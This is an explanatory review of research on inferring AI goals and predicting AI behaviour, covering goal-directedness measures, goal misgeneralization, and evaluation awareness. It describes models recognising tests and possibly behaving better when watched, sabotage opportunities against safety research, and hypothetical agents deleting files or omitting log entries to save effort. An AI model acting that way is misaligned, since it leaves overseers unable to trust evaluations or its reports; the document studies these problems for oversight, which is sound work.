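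The score measures evidence, which accumulates over repeated choices. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 90% of the time is about 40 times as likely as one that moves at random to do so in nine trials out of ten. Tasks with more decisions, or more options at each decision, allow higher scores, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

#### Habits that look like goals

A fixed habit can produce the same results as a goal. If the cheese is on the left in every trial, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that just tends to turn left will both go left. Putting the cheese on the right in half of the trials distinguishes them, because the mouse with the habit then gets the cheese only half the time.

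| Mouse | Score when the cheese is always on the left | Score when it is on each side half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Goes toward the cheese 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Goes left 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Goes away from the cheese 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

The cheese also has to be on each side equally often. If it is on the left in 70% of the trials, the mouse with a habit of going left finds it 66% of the time and scores about 0.08 bits, even though it doesn't want cheese. Hase and Bansal balanced their test items for a similar reason.

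The formula allows this mistake because it compares the goal only with random guessing. Orseau and colleagues' method gives more protection because the goal has to predict better than devices, which include rules such as "keep going left."

The mouse that avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that seeks it because MEG measures how unlikely the system's results are to be accidental, whether they are good or bad. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who prefers to separate the two cases can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

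#### What the measure requires

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested MEG on CliffWorld, a small simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while the wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. The score fell toward zero as the agent's moves became more random, as a measure of goal-directedness should.

To get these scores, the researchers had to work out which moves would serve the goal in every position. The chess observer can't do that, so he can't predict Kasparov's moves. A tester with a strong chess program could do this calculation and score Kasparov move by move, but nobody has such a program for most of what people want capable AI systems to do. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be infeasible for large problems, and that it requires access to the system's surroundings as well as a record of its behavior. The measures therefore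 still depend on predicting actions, which the airport case seemed to make unnecessary, and they work only when someone can reason from the goal to the actions.

### A goal for every behavior

An overseer who doesn't know a system's goal can search for the goal that best predicts its behavior. But an old objection to explaining things by their goals is that any behavior will fit some goal.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo state the objection as a theorem in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025) and prove it in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). Simon McGregor also co-wrote *Agents and Devices*, so the criticism comes partly from within the same line of research.

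In their framework, an analyst describes a system by imagining a world that it believes it is in, along with a kind of success that it wants to achieve at least once. The imagined world doesn't have to resemble the real one. Now take any system whose behavior isn't random, and imagine this world for it:

1. At each step, the world shows the system a random input, and there is a 3/4 chance of success.
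2. This goes on for as long as the system does exactly what it would in fact do.
3. The first time it does anything else, it falls into a "doom" world, where success never happens.

The real system never falls into the doom world, so it is certain to succeed eventually. A rival that always makes a different first move gets one chance and succeeds 75% of the time. A rival that first departs at the second step gets two chances and succeeds with probability 1 − (1/4)², or about 94%. Departing later, or only after certain inputs, raises the probability further, but never to 100%. The system's actual behavior is therefore the single best way to achieve this goal.

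The same method works for the 737's autothrottle. You could say that it stops moving the levers at 64 knots because it believes moving them would doom it.

In this framework, random behavior can't be the single best way to achieve a goal, because it is a mixture of fixed strategies and at least one of those does just as well. It can still be optimal for a trivial goal. If success is impossible whatever the system does, every way of behaving is equally good.

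McGregor and colleagues describe the result as a challenge for anyone who hopes to identify agents by their behavior, including Orseau and colleagues. If every system is pursuing some goal, finding a goal that fits one system doesn't distinguish it from the others. They also admit that explanations of the doom kind will rarely, if ever, be useful. To write one down, you must already know what the system does in every situation. The goal is only a copy of that behavior, so you can't learn anything new from it.

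The two measures treat such goals differently. MacDermott and colleagues let the researcher choose which variables the goal may refer to, and recommend leaving out the system's own actions, because otherwise any system that behaves consistently gets the maximum score for wanting to do exactly what it does. So they think we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes.

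Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing long descriptions. In the most general version of their method, each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its starting weight. A doom goal has to contain the system's whole rule of behavior, so it starts with very little weight.

The penalty is hard to set fairly, though. If a device can be any computer program, then a planning program with a goal written into it counts as a device, and the difference between explaining a system as an agent and as a device shrinks. If the researcher also penalizes programs that take a long time to run, agents get an unfair advantage, because the method doesn't count the time their planning takes. Orseau and colleagues propose a larger penalty on complicated goals to make up for this. These choices hardly matter for a program like AlphaGo, where one description is vastly shorter than the other, but they could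 determine whether a thermostat is classed as an agent or a device.

### Whether the measurement is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their arguments concern special cases of the mouse example. If there is no cheese, for instance, no route is better than any other, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that is wandering about. MEG gives both zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in that situation, so the wandering mouse counts as maximally goal-directed.

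This is a problem only if the score is supposed to describe the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese. They say that a low score doesn't prove a system has no goal.

The objection about detail is harder to answer, because many different goals fit the same behavior. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may want cheese now or be just as happy to have it later. A tennis player may want to win or to win by a wide margin. We could always make another goal by adding a condition.

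In the CliffWorld experiments, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, so that reaching any of them counted, and gave the agent the best strategy for that goal. Its score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because more strategies now did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. But when the researchers searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behavior, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so the search found a narrower goal, made up of only those squares, that predicted its behavior well.

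A theorem in the same paper shows a similar problem with means and ends. If a system can affect a target only through an intermediate step, it will score at least as high for the step as for the target. The mouse can get the cheese only by being on the right square, so it scores at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese. This helps an overseer who worries about a long-term plan, because she can look for signs of it in what the system does today. But she can't tell from the score whether the step or the target is the system's actual goal.

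Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the method assumes a single agent. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese, and each decides where to go partly by guessing what the other will do. Their decisions then depend on each other, and the diagram that MEG relies on can't contain such a loop. Methods from game theory can handle it, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits the method's use for AI agents that work alongside people and other agents.

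Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Most of the researchers they criticize would agree with much of this. Dennett held that taking the intentional stance is the observer's choice, and Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions.

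An overseer does not need an objective fact about what a system "really" wants, as long as she can predict its behavior well from the goal she attributes to it. Two passengers may disagree about whether a driver wants to reach the airport or to please his friend. Both will predict that the car arrives at the airport, and both can check whether it does.

### Simple goals that predict in many settings

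The best reply to the claim that some goal fits any behavior is that a simple goal could easily have failed to fit. Suppose an observer writes down 16 possible goals before she watches a system make 20 choices between two options. There are about a million possible sequences of choices. If each goal implies exactly one sequence, a system that chooses at random has at most a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching any goal on her list. If the system does match one, she has very probably learned something about it.

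A doom goal matches too, but it would have matched whichever of the million patterns had occurred, so the match is not evidence for it. It also doesn't help her predict choice 21. She can write one doom goal that requires the system to pick the first option next and another that requires the second, and both fit everything she has seen. From the simple goal, she can derive a definite prediction and test it.

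The variety of the settings matters as much as the number of choices. Twenty trials with the cheese on the left would add very little to the first few. The evidence for a goal is stronger if it still predicts what the mouse does when the cheese moves, the maze changes shape and the usual path is blocked, because most explanations based on habit would fail those tests.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, build simplicity into the measure itself. They ask whether a system behaves like one that is nearly the best possible at pursuing a *sparse* goal, meaning one that rewards only a few states of the world. This excludes goals that specify what to do at every step. Their score is a ratio:

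*G* = P(behavior | strategy chosen for a random sparse goal) / P(behavior | strategy chosen in a less goal-directed way)

The ratio's denominator might use strategies picked at random or strategies for goals that give rewards everywhere. Training a classifier to tell the numerator's strategies from the denominator's gives an estimate of the ratio.

One experiment used 10,000 small simulated worlds, each with ten states and four actions. Half of the worlds had the best strategy for a set of goals, and the other half had a random strategy. The classifier's most useful clue for telling the two kinds of strategy apart was whether the strategy stayed in the same state. Strategies it rated as more goal-directed stayed put less and reached states with more ways out.

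They also trained copies of the language model Llama 2 on math problems, giving some copies feedback on every word fragment of the answer and others on just one, as an analogy to a sparse goal. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds from their internal activity, even for copies trained on a different set of problems. This doesn't show that the copies with sparse feedback had acquired goals, since the classifier may only have detected traces of the training method.

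Other attempts to find goals inside a system have had mixed results. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to identify the task from each network's weights and did no better than chance. Their networks had little in common with Llama 2, so we can't infer much about one result from the other. Still, an overseer can't yet rely on looking inside a model to determine which goal it has.

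Simplicity also depends on the observer's vocabulary. "Reach the magenta balloon" is a short description for someone who already has the idea of a balloon, and Orseau and colleagues chose to put the four balloons on the list of possible goals. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, which may track features of the world that people have no words for. If the true goal isn't on the observer's list, a simple goal that overlaps with it may predict the system well for a long time, as the nearest squares did in CliffWorld. But an observer who thought those squares were the agent's only goal couldn't predict where it would go if someone fenced them off.

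## Whether prediction scores hold in situations that were not tested

The first disagreement between supporters and critics of prediction tests is over what an overseer's success on the sampled cases shows about untested cases that are rare or new.

An overseer who has learned the system's rule or goal may get the same score as one who has learned a pattern that held only in the sample. By itself, the score is only statistical evidence, and weak evidence about rare events.

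### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose a company's coding agent deletes files that nobody asked it to delete in about one of every 10,000 tasks. An overseer who doesn't know this watches 300 tasks chosen at random and predicts each time that the agent will leave the files alone. She has a 97% chance of getting all 300 right. If the company gives the agent 50,000 tasks a day, it will delete somebody's files about five times a day.

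Her perfect score does rule something out. If her true miss rate is *p*, the chance that she gets *n* predictions right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Correct predictions in a row | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Chance of meeting a 1-in-10,000 behavior at least once |
|---|---|---|
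| 30 | About 10% | 0.3% |
| 300 | About 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 95% |

If a person makes 300 predictions without an error, the 95% upper limit on her miss rate is about 1%. Someone with a higher miss rate would get through 300 predictions without an error less than one time in twenty. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that her miss rate is below 1%. A single error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

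To rule out a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a person would need to make about 30,000 correct predictions. At one a minute for eight hours a day, that would take about three months. An AI simulator would be faster, but Poché and colleagues' simulators often did the task themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers.

A tester who knows which situations are likely to cause a failure needs far fewer cases to see one. Suppose the agent deletes files only when the disk is full, which happens in one task out of 1,000. If its overall deletion rate is one in 10,000 tasks, it deletes files in about one of every ten full-disk tasks. A tester who fills the disk on purpose then has a 95% chance of seeing a deletion within about 30 tasks. Sarter and Woods used the same approach when they designed a flight around the situations that pilots found difficult.

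A tester has to think of full disks before she can include them in a test. Someone who understands how the agent manages storage might think of this, while someone who has only watched it complete ordinary tasks probably wouldn't. Understanding the system therefore matters even to a tester who cares only about statistics, because it helps her choose which cases to sample.

### Situations missing from the test

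The calculation assumes that the tester draws her cases at random from the same situations in which people will use the system. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that even an ordinary benchmark score depends on this assumption. Suppose a share *s* of real use consists of situations that the test left out. In the worst case, the overseer is wrong about all of them, so her limit becomes

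miss rate in use ≤ (1 − *s*) × 3/*n* + *s*

If a test leaves out 5% of real use, someone who correctly predicts all 30,000 test cases could still be wrong in up to about 5% of real use, and 30 million correct predictions would not lower that limit. A random sample of last month's tasks can also leave out part of current use if the company has since found new customers or given the agent new tools.

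Someone who predicts from a goal, like the passenger on the way to the airport, can also make predictions about situations outside the sample. But she needs to have identified the right goal, and two goals can lead to the same behavior throughout training and different behavior afterward.

### What people infer from a few answers

Most people who use a language model ask it a few questions and guess from the answers what else it can do. Vafa and colleagues use the term *human generalization function* for a person's belief about whether a model will answer one question correctly, given how it answered another.

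Survey participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. It didn't name any particular model.

For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their minds. So the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

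These habits can make a more capable model do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Users who try the first model will give it only arithmetic, which it will get right. After trying the second, they may reasonably conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it single-variable problems too, which it will get wrong.

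To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight of them with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have. They scored the match as

score = (Σ belief in right answers + α × Σ doubt about wrong answers) / (number right + α × number wrong)

where belief runs from 0 to 1, and doubt is 1 minus belief. With α = 1, right and wrong answers count equally. For someone who will use a model only when she is 99% sure of it, α is 99, so wrong answers count 99 times as much.

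With α = 1, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. With α = 99, it had the lowest, 0.379, and a much weaker model called Alpaca had the highest, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious.

The gap at high stakes is very small, though. When α is 99, the score is almost the same as people's average doubt about the wrong answers. People would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, compared with 61% for Alpaca's. The calculation also used only 500 sampled pairs of questions and relied on BERT's estimates of what people would believe. This is weak evidence that larger models mislead people more, but better evidence that people expected too much of all eight models on the questions they got wrong.

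#### Errors on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether users could avoid errors by giving a model only easy questions. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on adding numbers, unscrambling words, naming cities near a given place, answering science questions, and reworking information such as a conference schedule. They phrased each question in 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers.

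In one study, researchers rated how hard questions seemed on a scale from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail them. Models generally made more errors on the questions that people thought were harder.

There was almost no level of difficulty at which a user could rely on the models' answers. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, although it answered the easier science questions almost perfectly. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail on "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed on "3913 + 92 =".

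A second study tested whether people catch models' errors when they see the answers, and participants often judged wrong answers to be correct. The risk of this was low only for easy additions and for a wider range of scrambled words, where checking an answer takes little effort. Older models often gave no usable answer, which at least made the failure obvious, but newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer.

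Most of the participants were not experts, so specialists might have caught more of the errors in their own fields.

#### What has changed since

All the models in these two studies date from 2023 or earlier, and Zhou and colleagues left out systems that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning, so the error rates in these studies don't describe current models. The uneven pattern has outlasted the particular errors. According to the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic mistakes in long tasks.

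In Hong and Roth's 2026 experiment, explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. This experiment also used an old model, GPT-4, so its results are better evidence about people than about current AI.

Better models may make extrapolation harder in one respect. Someone who tries a model that is wrong half the time will soon learn what it gets wrong. If a model is wrong once in 100 answers, a user who tries 30 questions has a 74% chance of seeing no errors, which would leave her with no examples from which to learn where the errors are.

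### Evaluation awareness

The 737's autothrottle works the same way whether or not an examiner is in the cockpit, but some machines behave differently when they are tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that engineers had written to recognize an official emissions test and fully clean the exhaust only then. A language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because a test prompt often looks different from an ordinary request.

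*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that testers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often this happens. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of a research assistant inside an AI company. The assistant had to help with work such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself, and had chances to sabotage that work. Another AI model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's actions.

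The researchers counted how often a model mentioned, even in passing, that it might be in a test. The table shows the results for two Anthropic models from late 2025.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release version) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so its score of zero means little.

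The researchers also tested whether the models could recognize a test when told to try. For comparison, they used records of their colleagues' real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They ran the same kinds of tasks through their simulation, then showed models one real record and one simulated record. The best model identified the simulation 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

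The models distinguished the sabotage scenarios from real use much more easily, often citing the high stakes and sensitive subject. The simulated surroundings were therefore fairly convincing, but the models could recognize the test from the task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reached a similar conclusion with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their awareness of being tested depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked.

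Making test environments more realistic won't solve the problem of models recognizing tests. Testers want to find out what a model does when it has a chance to sabotage safety research, but few models have had that chance in real use. A model with this information could reasonably infer from such a chance that it is being tested.

#### Why the rates differ so much

Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in 26.5% to 36.3% of cases in UK AISI's scenarios. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10% to 15% for the same model in other behavioral audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. The rates depend on the scenarios and on what counts as a mention, so a single percentage doesn't describe the model in general. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Neo Research, a lab in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of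 60% for evaluation awareness. That score is hard to interpret for the same reason.

The measured rate of evaluation awareness also depends on which text the tester reads. *Value Leakage* (2026) compared the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, a newer Anthropic model, with summaries of that reasoning. An AI judge found clear evaluation awareness in 5.1% of the full texts and 2.6% of the summaries, so a tester who could read only the summaries would have missed about half of the cases. Weaker signs, such as a remark that the prompt was trying to manipulate the model, appeared in 53% of the full texts and 29% of the summaries.

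In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined whether the internal activity of six open-weight models differs between tests and real use. They first recorded how each model's activity changed when a prompt announced an AI evaluator instead of a real user. They then checked whether the same signal separated real conversations from questions in a test of honesty.

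At the best layer of each network, the signal ranked the two kinds of prompt in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness of the test, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which responses would mention a test.

The signal may partly reflect something other than testing, since questions from an honesty benchmark also differ from ordinary chats in subject and style. But when the researchers artificially strengthened it in some of the models, those models wrote about being tested more often. The signal evidently has some connection with the idea of a test, even though its natural strength doesn't predict when a model will mention one.

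### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model may detect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. Souly and colleagues found that models' outputs often included remarks that a scenario could be a test, but the models then did the task and later reasoned as if the scenario were real. Counting such remarks measures how often models detect a possible test, but researchers can only tell whether detection changes behavior by comparing what models do with and without it.

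Sometimes a model's behavior in tests differs from its behavior elsewhere only in style. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the same kinds of problems in exam-like or everyday wording. The model reasoned at greater length when the wording was exam-like, but its answers were not consistently more accurate. An overseer could have predicted its answers about as well without considering the wording, but would have needed to consider it to predict the length of the reasoning.

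*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's published safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during training, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, which suggests that some of its good behavior in tests depended on suspecting that it was being tested. But a model that is less alert to suspicious content might also be easier to lead into bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that suspicion.

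Bharadwaj summarizes work by UK AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer than they are.

When other researchers inserted remarks about being tested into open-weight models' reasoning, or deleted them, the models' answers usually changed very little. These results could still be compatible with the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its answer before it writes anything about a test, deleting the remark will leave the suspicion in place, but suppressing the internal features might remove it.

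A model might also change its behavior without mentioning a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitoring only a model's output will miss this. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* says that Anthropic's Mythos model has already done this, with no trace in its chain of thought. The evidence therefore doesn't show that every mention of a test spoils the result, or that a transcript without one is safe to trust.

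### Scores gathered only in tests

A perfect prediction score is weaker evidence about real use if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and an overseer correctly predicts good behavior in 300 tests. If the model recognized 90% of them, only 30 tests showed how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The upper limit on the overseer's miss rate in real use is then about 10% instead of 1%. If the model recognized all of them, the score sets no upper limit, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

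At the less extreme rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, the model would mention a test in 36.3% of 300 cases, leaving about 191 cases and raising the limit to about 1.6%. That limit is too high if noticing a test made no difference to the model's behavior, and too low if the model also recognized tests without mentioning them.

UK AISI's own main result may not hold in situations that were not tested. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but people reviewed some of these and judged every one they reviewed to be a false alarm. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls the result encouraging but warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success. The tests might then include no situation in which such a model would act. Heidari and colleagues describe another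 instance of this problem, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test distorts the results less if it is equally common in tests and in real use. Souly and colleagues argue that if the tasks are the same in both, a model that suspects a test because of the task will also suspect one in real use, and the test will still represent its behavior fairly. Testers should therefore compare how often a model suspects a test in the two settings. A rate of 20% in both would be less worrying than 10% in tests and none in real use.

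The tester can also score predictions on real work. The overseer writes down what the agent will do with a customer's next task before seeing the result, and the tester scores a random sample of these predictions. The tester then doesn't have to imitate real use, but ruling out a rare behavior takes just as many cases, and the behavior may harm a customer the first time the overseer fails to predict it. The method also works only for behavior that someone can check afterward. If the agent hides a bug in its code and nobody finds it, the overseer's prediction that the code would be sound will count as correct.

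## Whether the pattern of wrong predictions can reveal a different goal

An overseer who gets 90 out of 100 predictions right has ten errors to explain. She may have been wrong about the system's rules, state or inputs (model mismatch), or the system may have been pursuing a different objective (goal-directed divergence). Her score is 90% in both cases, so she can learn more from which predictions failed and what the system did instead.

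### The coin-collecting agent

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an AI agent to play it. The agent got a reward only for reaching the coin, and in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

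In those levels, "it seeks the coin" and "it seeks the right-hand end" implied the same actions. An observer could have predicted the agent equally well with either theory, and more levels of the same kind would not have shown which was right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. An agent can also fail because its skills break down, in which case it dies or gets stuck. Both failures mean fewer coins, but an agent that dodges every enemy on its way to the wrong place still has its skills.

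A success rate alone can make an agent with a different goal look like a clumsy coin-seeker, since a character that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the researchers had randomized its position, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues' agent, however, missed the coin less often than one that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

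Moving the coin ruled out one theory but left several others. An agent that ends up at the right-hand end may be trying to go right, or it may be heading for the wall. To distinguish between these goals, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, which supports the theory that it is trying to go right.

Training on a few levels where the theories predict different behavior also greatly changed what an agent learned. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level.

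Langosco and colleagues also tested whether a calculation could distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. They used the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares a goal with a fixed rule as explanations of a path. In a small grid, one system always went to the place where its target had been during training. The method gave a 99.99% probability that this system was an agent with a goal. The probability was about 7% for another system, which had memorized a single route and moved at random if it started anywhere else. The errors were enough to reveal a goal in this test, but the researchers had listed every possible goal in advance, and they warn that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger worlds.

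*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many examples of goal misgeneralization rely on very simple systems. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent rewarded for opening chests went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. This is a good reason not to assume that language models will fail as the game agents did, but a model that can explain an aim may still not pursue it.

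### An agent that omits log entries

In a hypothetical example, a company requires its coding agent to write a log entry after each action so that people can check its work. An overseer predicts that the agent will write all of the next 100 entries, but it omits 10. Half of the 100 entries are easy to write and half are laborious.

She considers two hypotheses. If the agent is confused about when it has to log, it will omit 10% of both the easy and the laborious entries. If it is saving effort, it will omit 2% of the easy entries and 18% of the laborious ones.

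| Hypothesis | Expected omissions in 50 easy entries | Expected omissions in 50 laborious entries | Accuracy of predicting "it will log" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 5 | 5 | 90% |
| Saves effort | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Both hypotheses fit the overall score perfectly. Suppose she now sorts the omissions and finds one among the easy entries and nine among the laborious ones. The probability of that record is proportional to

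confusion: 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ × 0.1⁹ × 0.9⁴¹

saves effort: 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹ × 0.18⁹ × 0.82⁴¹

The second number is about 57 times the first, so the pattern favors "saves effort" by about 57 to 1. If she had found five omissions of each kind, the pattern would have favored confusion by about 236 to 1.

With only ten errors, the result is fragile. If one of the nine omissions had fallen among the easy entries instead, the odds would drop to about 5 to 1. If two had, the evidence would favor confusion by 2 to 1. The overseer also has to choose the rates of 2% and 18% before she looks, because choosing them afterward would let her pick the rates that best fit the result. These rates match it exactly, so no other pair could have given odds above 57 to 1 over confusion.

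Even fairly calculated odds of 57 to 1 from the test don't make it almost certain that the agent is saving effort. If she had good reason beforehand to think confusion 20 times as likely, the final odds are only about 3 to 1. Investigators of real incidents often start by presuming that ordinary error is more likely. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches public reports for signs that AI systems have schemed, uses an AI classifier instructed to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. According to the paper, ordinary error is likely to become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behavior as models improve.

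The laborious entries are also the long ones, so a third hypothesis is that the agent tries to write every entry, but a fault in the logging software loses 2% of short entries and 18% of long ones. This hypothesis gives the observed pattern the same probability as "saves effort" does, so the odds between the two hypotheses don't change, however many more entries of these two kinds the overseer collects.

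She needs entries whose length doesn't match the effort they take. The agent might have to paste in a long file, which is easy, or report a single number that takes an hour to work out. These entries serve the same purpose as moving the coin. Until she has them, she can tell from the errors that something about the laborious entries matters, but not whether it is the agent's objective or a bug.

### Goals and flaws that predict the same behavior

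Suppose she runs that test and finds that effort matters and length doesn't. She can now predict the omissions well. One explanation is that the agent's goal is to save effort. Another is that its goal is to keep complete logs, but it tends to give up on laborious ones, like someone who wants to get fit but keeps skipping the gym.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't settle questions of this kind. They were studying how an AI system could work out what people want from what they do. They split the person into two parts. The *reward function*, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. The *planner*, *p*, turns those wants into behavior and contains all her skill and all her flaws. If π is her complete behavior, meaning what she does in every possible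 situation, an explanation fits when

*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only π and has to infer both the planner *p* and the reward function *R* from it. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and trying to work out the first. For any reward function, some planner turns it into π. The easiest one to construct produces π whatever the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's policy, π, perfectly. She would therefore score 100% on every prediction test, including tests in new situations, but still could not tell what the person wants.

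#### Why simplicity doesn't help

If we assume that a system is reasonably good at reaching its goal, we can look for the simplest goal that fits its behavior. This counts against the "doom" goals, which take far longer to describe than "reach the magenta balloon." Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and let the planner vary as well as the goal, and simplicity then no longer helps identify the goal.

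They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Anything that fits π can be used to generate π, so it can't be much shorter than π itself. Several useless explanations come very close to this minimum:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always does what she wants most.
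- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and always does what she wants least.

A sensible explanation is probably longer than a useless one. To say that someone wants to save money but overspends when she is tired, you have to specify how tired, how much and on what. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the behavior alone doesn't determine these details, because people from different cultures disagree about which choices are irrational, and even one person's judgment can change from day to day. They offer this step as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. If they are right, someone who prefers simpler explanations will tend to choose a useless one over a sensible one.

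Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. We could explain Kasparov's moves by saying that he wants to win and chooses the best moves for winning, or that he wants to lose and always chooses the worst moves for losing. Both explanations predict the same moves, and the second needs only a few more words. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness can't distinguish a goal from its opposite either.

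The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that in any reasonable language, a short program can turn an explanation into its opposite or into one of the useless ones.

#### What added assumptions do

People often agree when they judge each other's goals. If a friend burns the dinner, we still assume he wanted to eat it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody can learn them from behavior alone.

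If we assume that an agent always acts in the best way for its goal, we can work out the goal by watching the agent in enough different environments, apart from harmless differences such as the scale of the numbers used to express it. The coin experiment relied on a weaker assumption of the same kind. Observers assumed that an agent that skillfully runs right has the goal of going right, rather than the goal of getting the coin and a strange compulsion to run past it.

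Many methods for inferring what an agent wants assume that it usually picks the better option and makes mistakes at random. If the agent has a systematic flaw, these methods treat the flaw as something the agent wants. Other methods allow for particular flaws, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the agent's preferences, but this works only if the agent's real flaw is among them.

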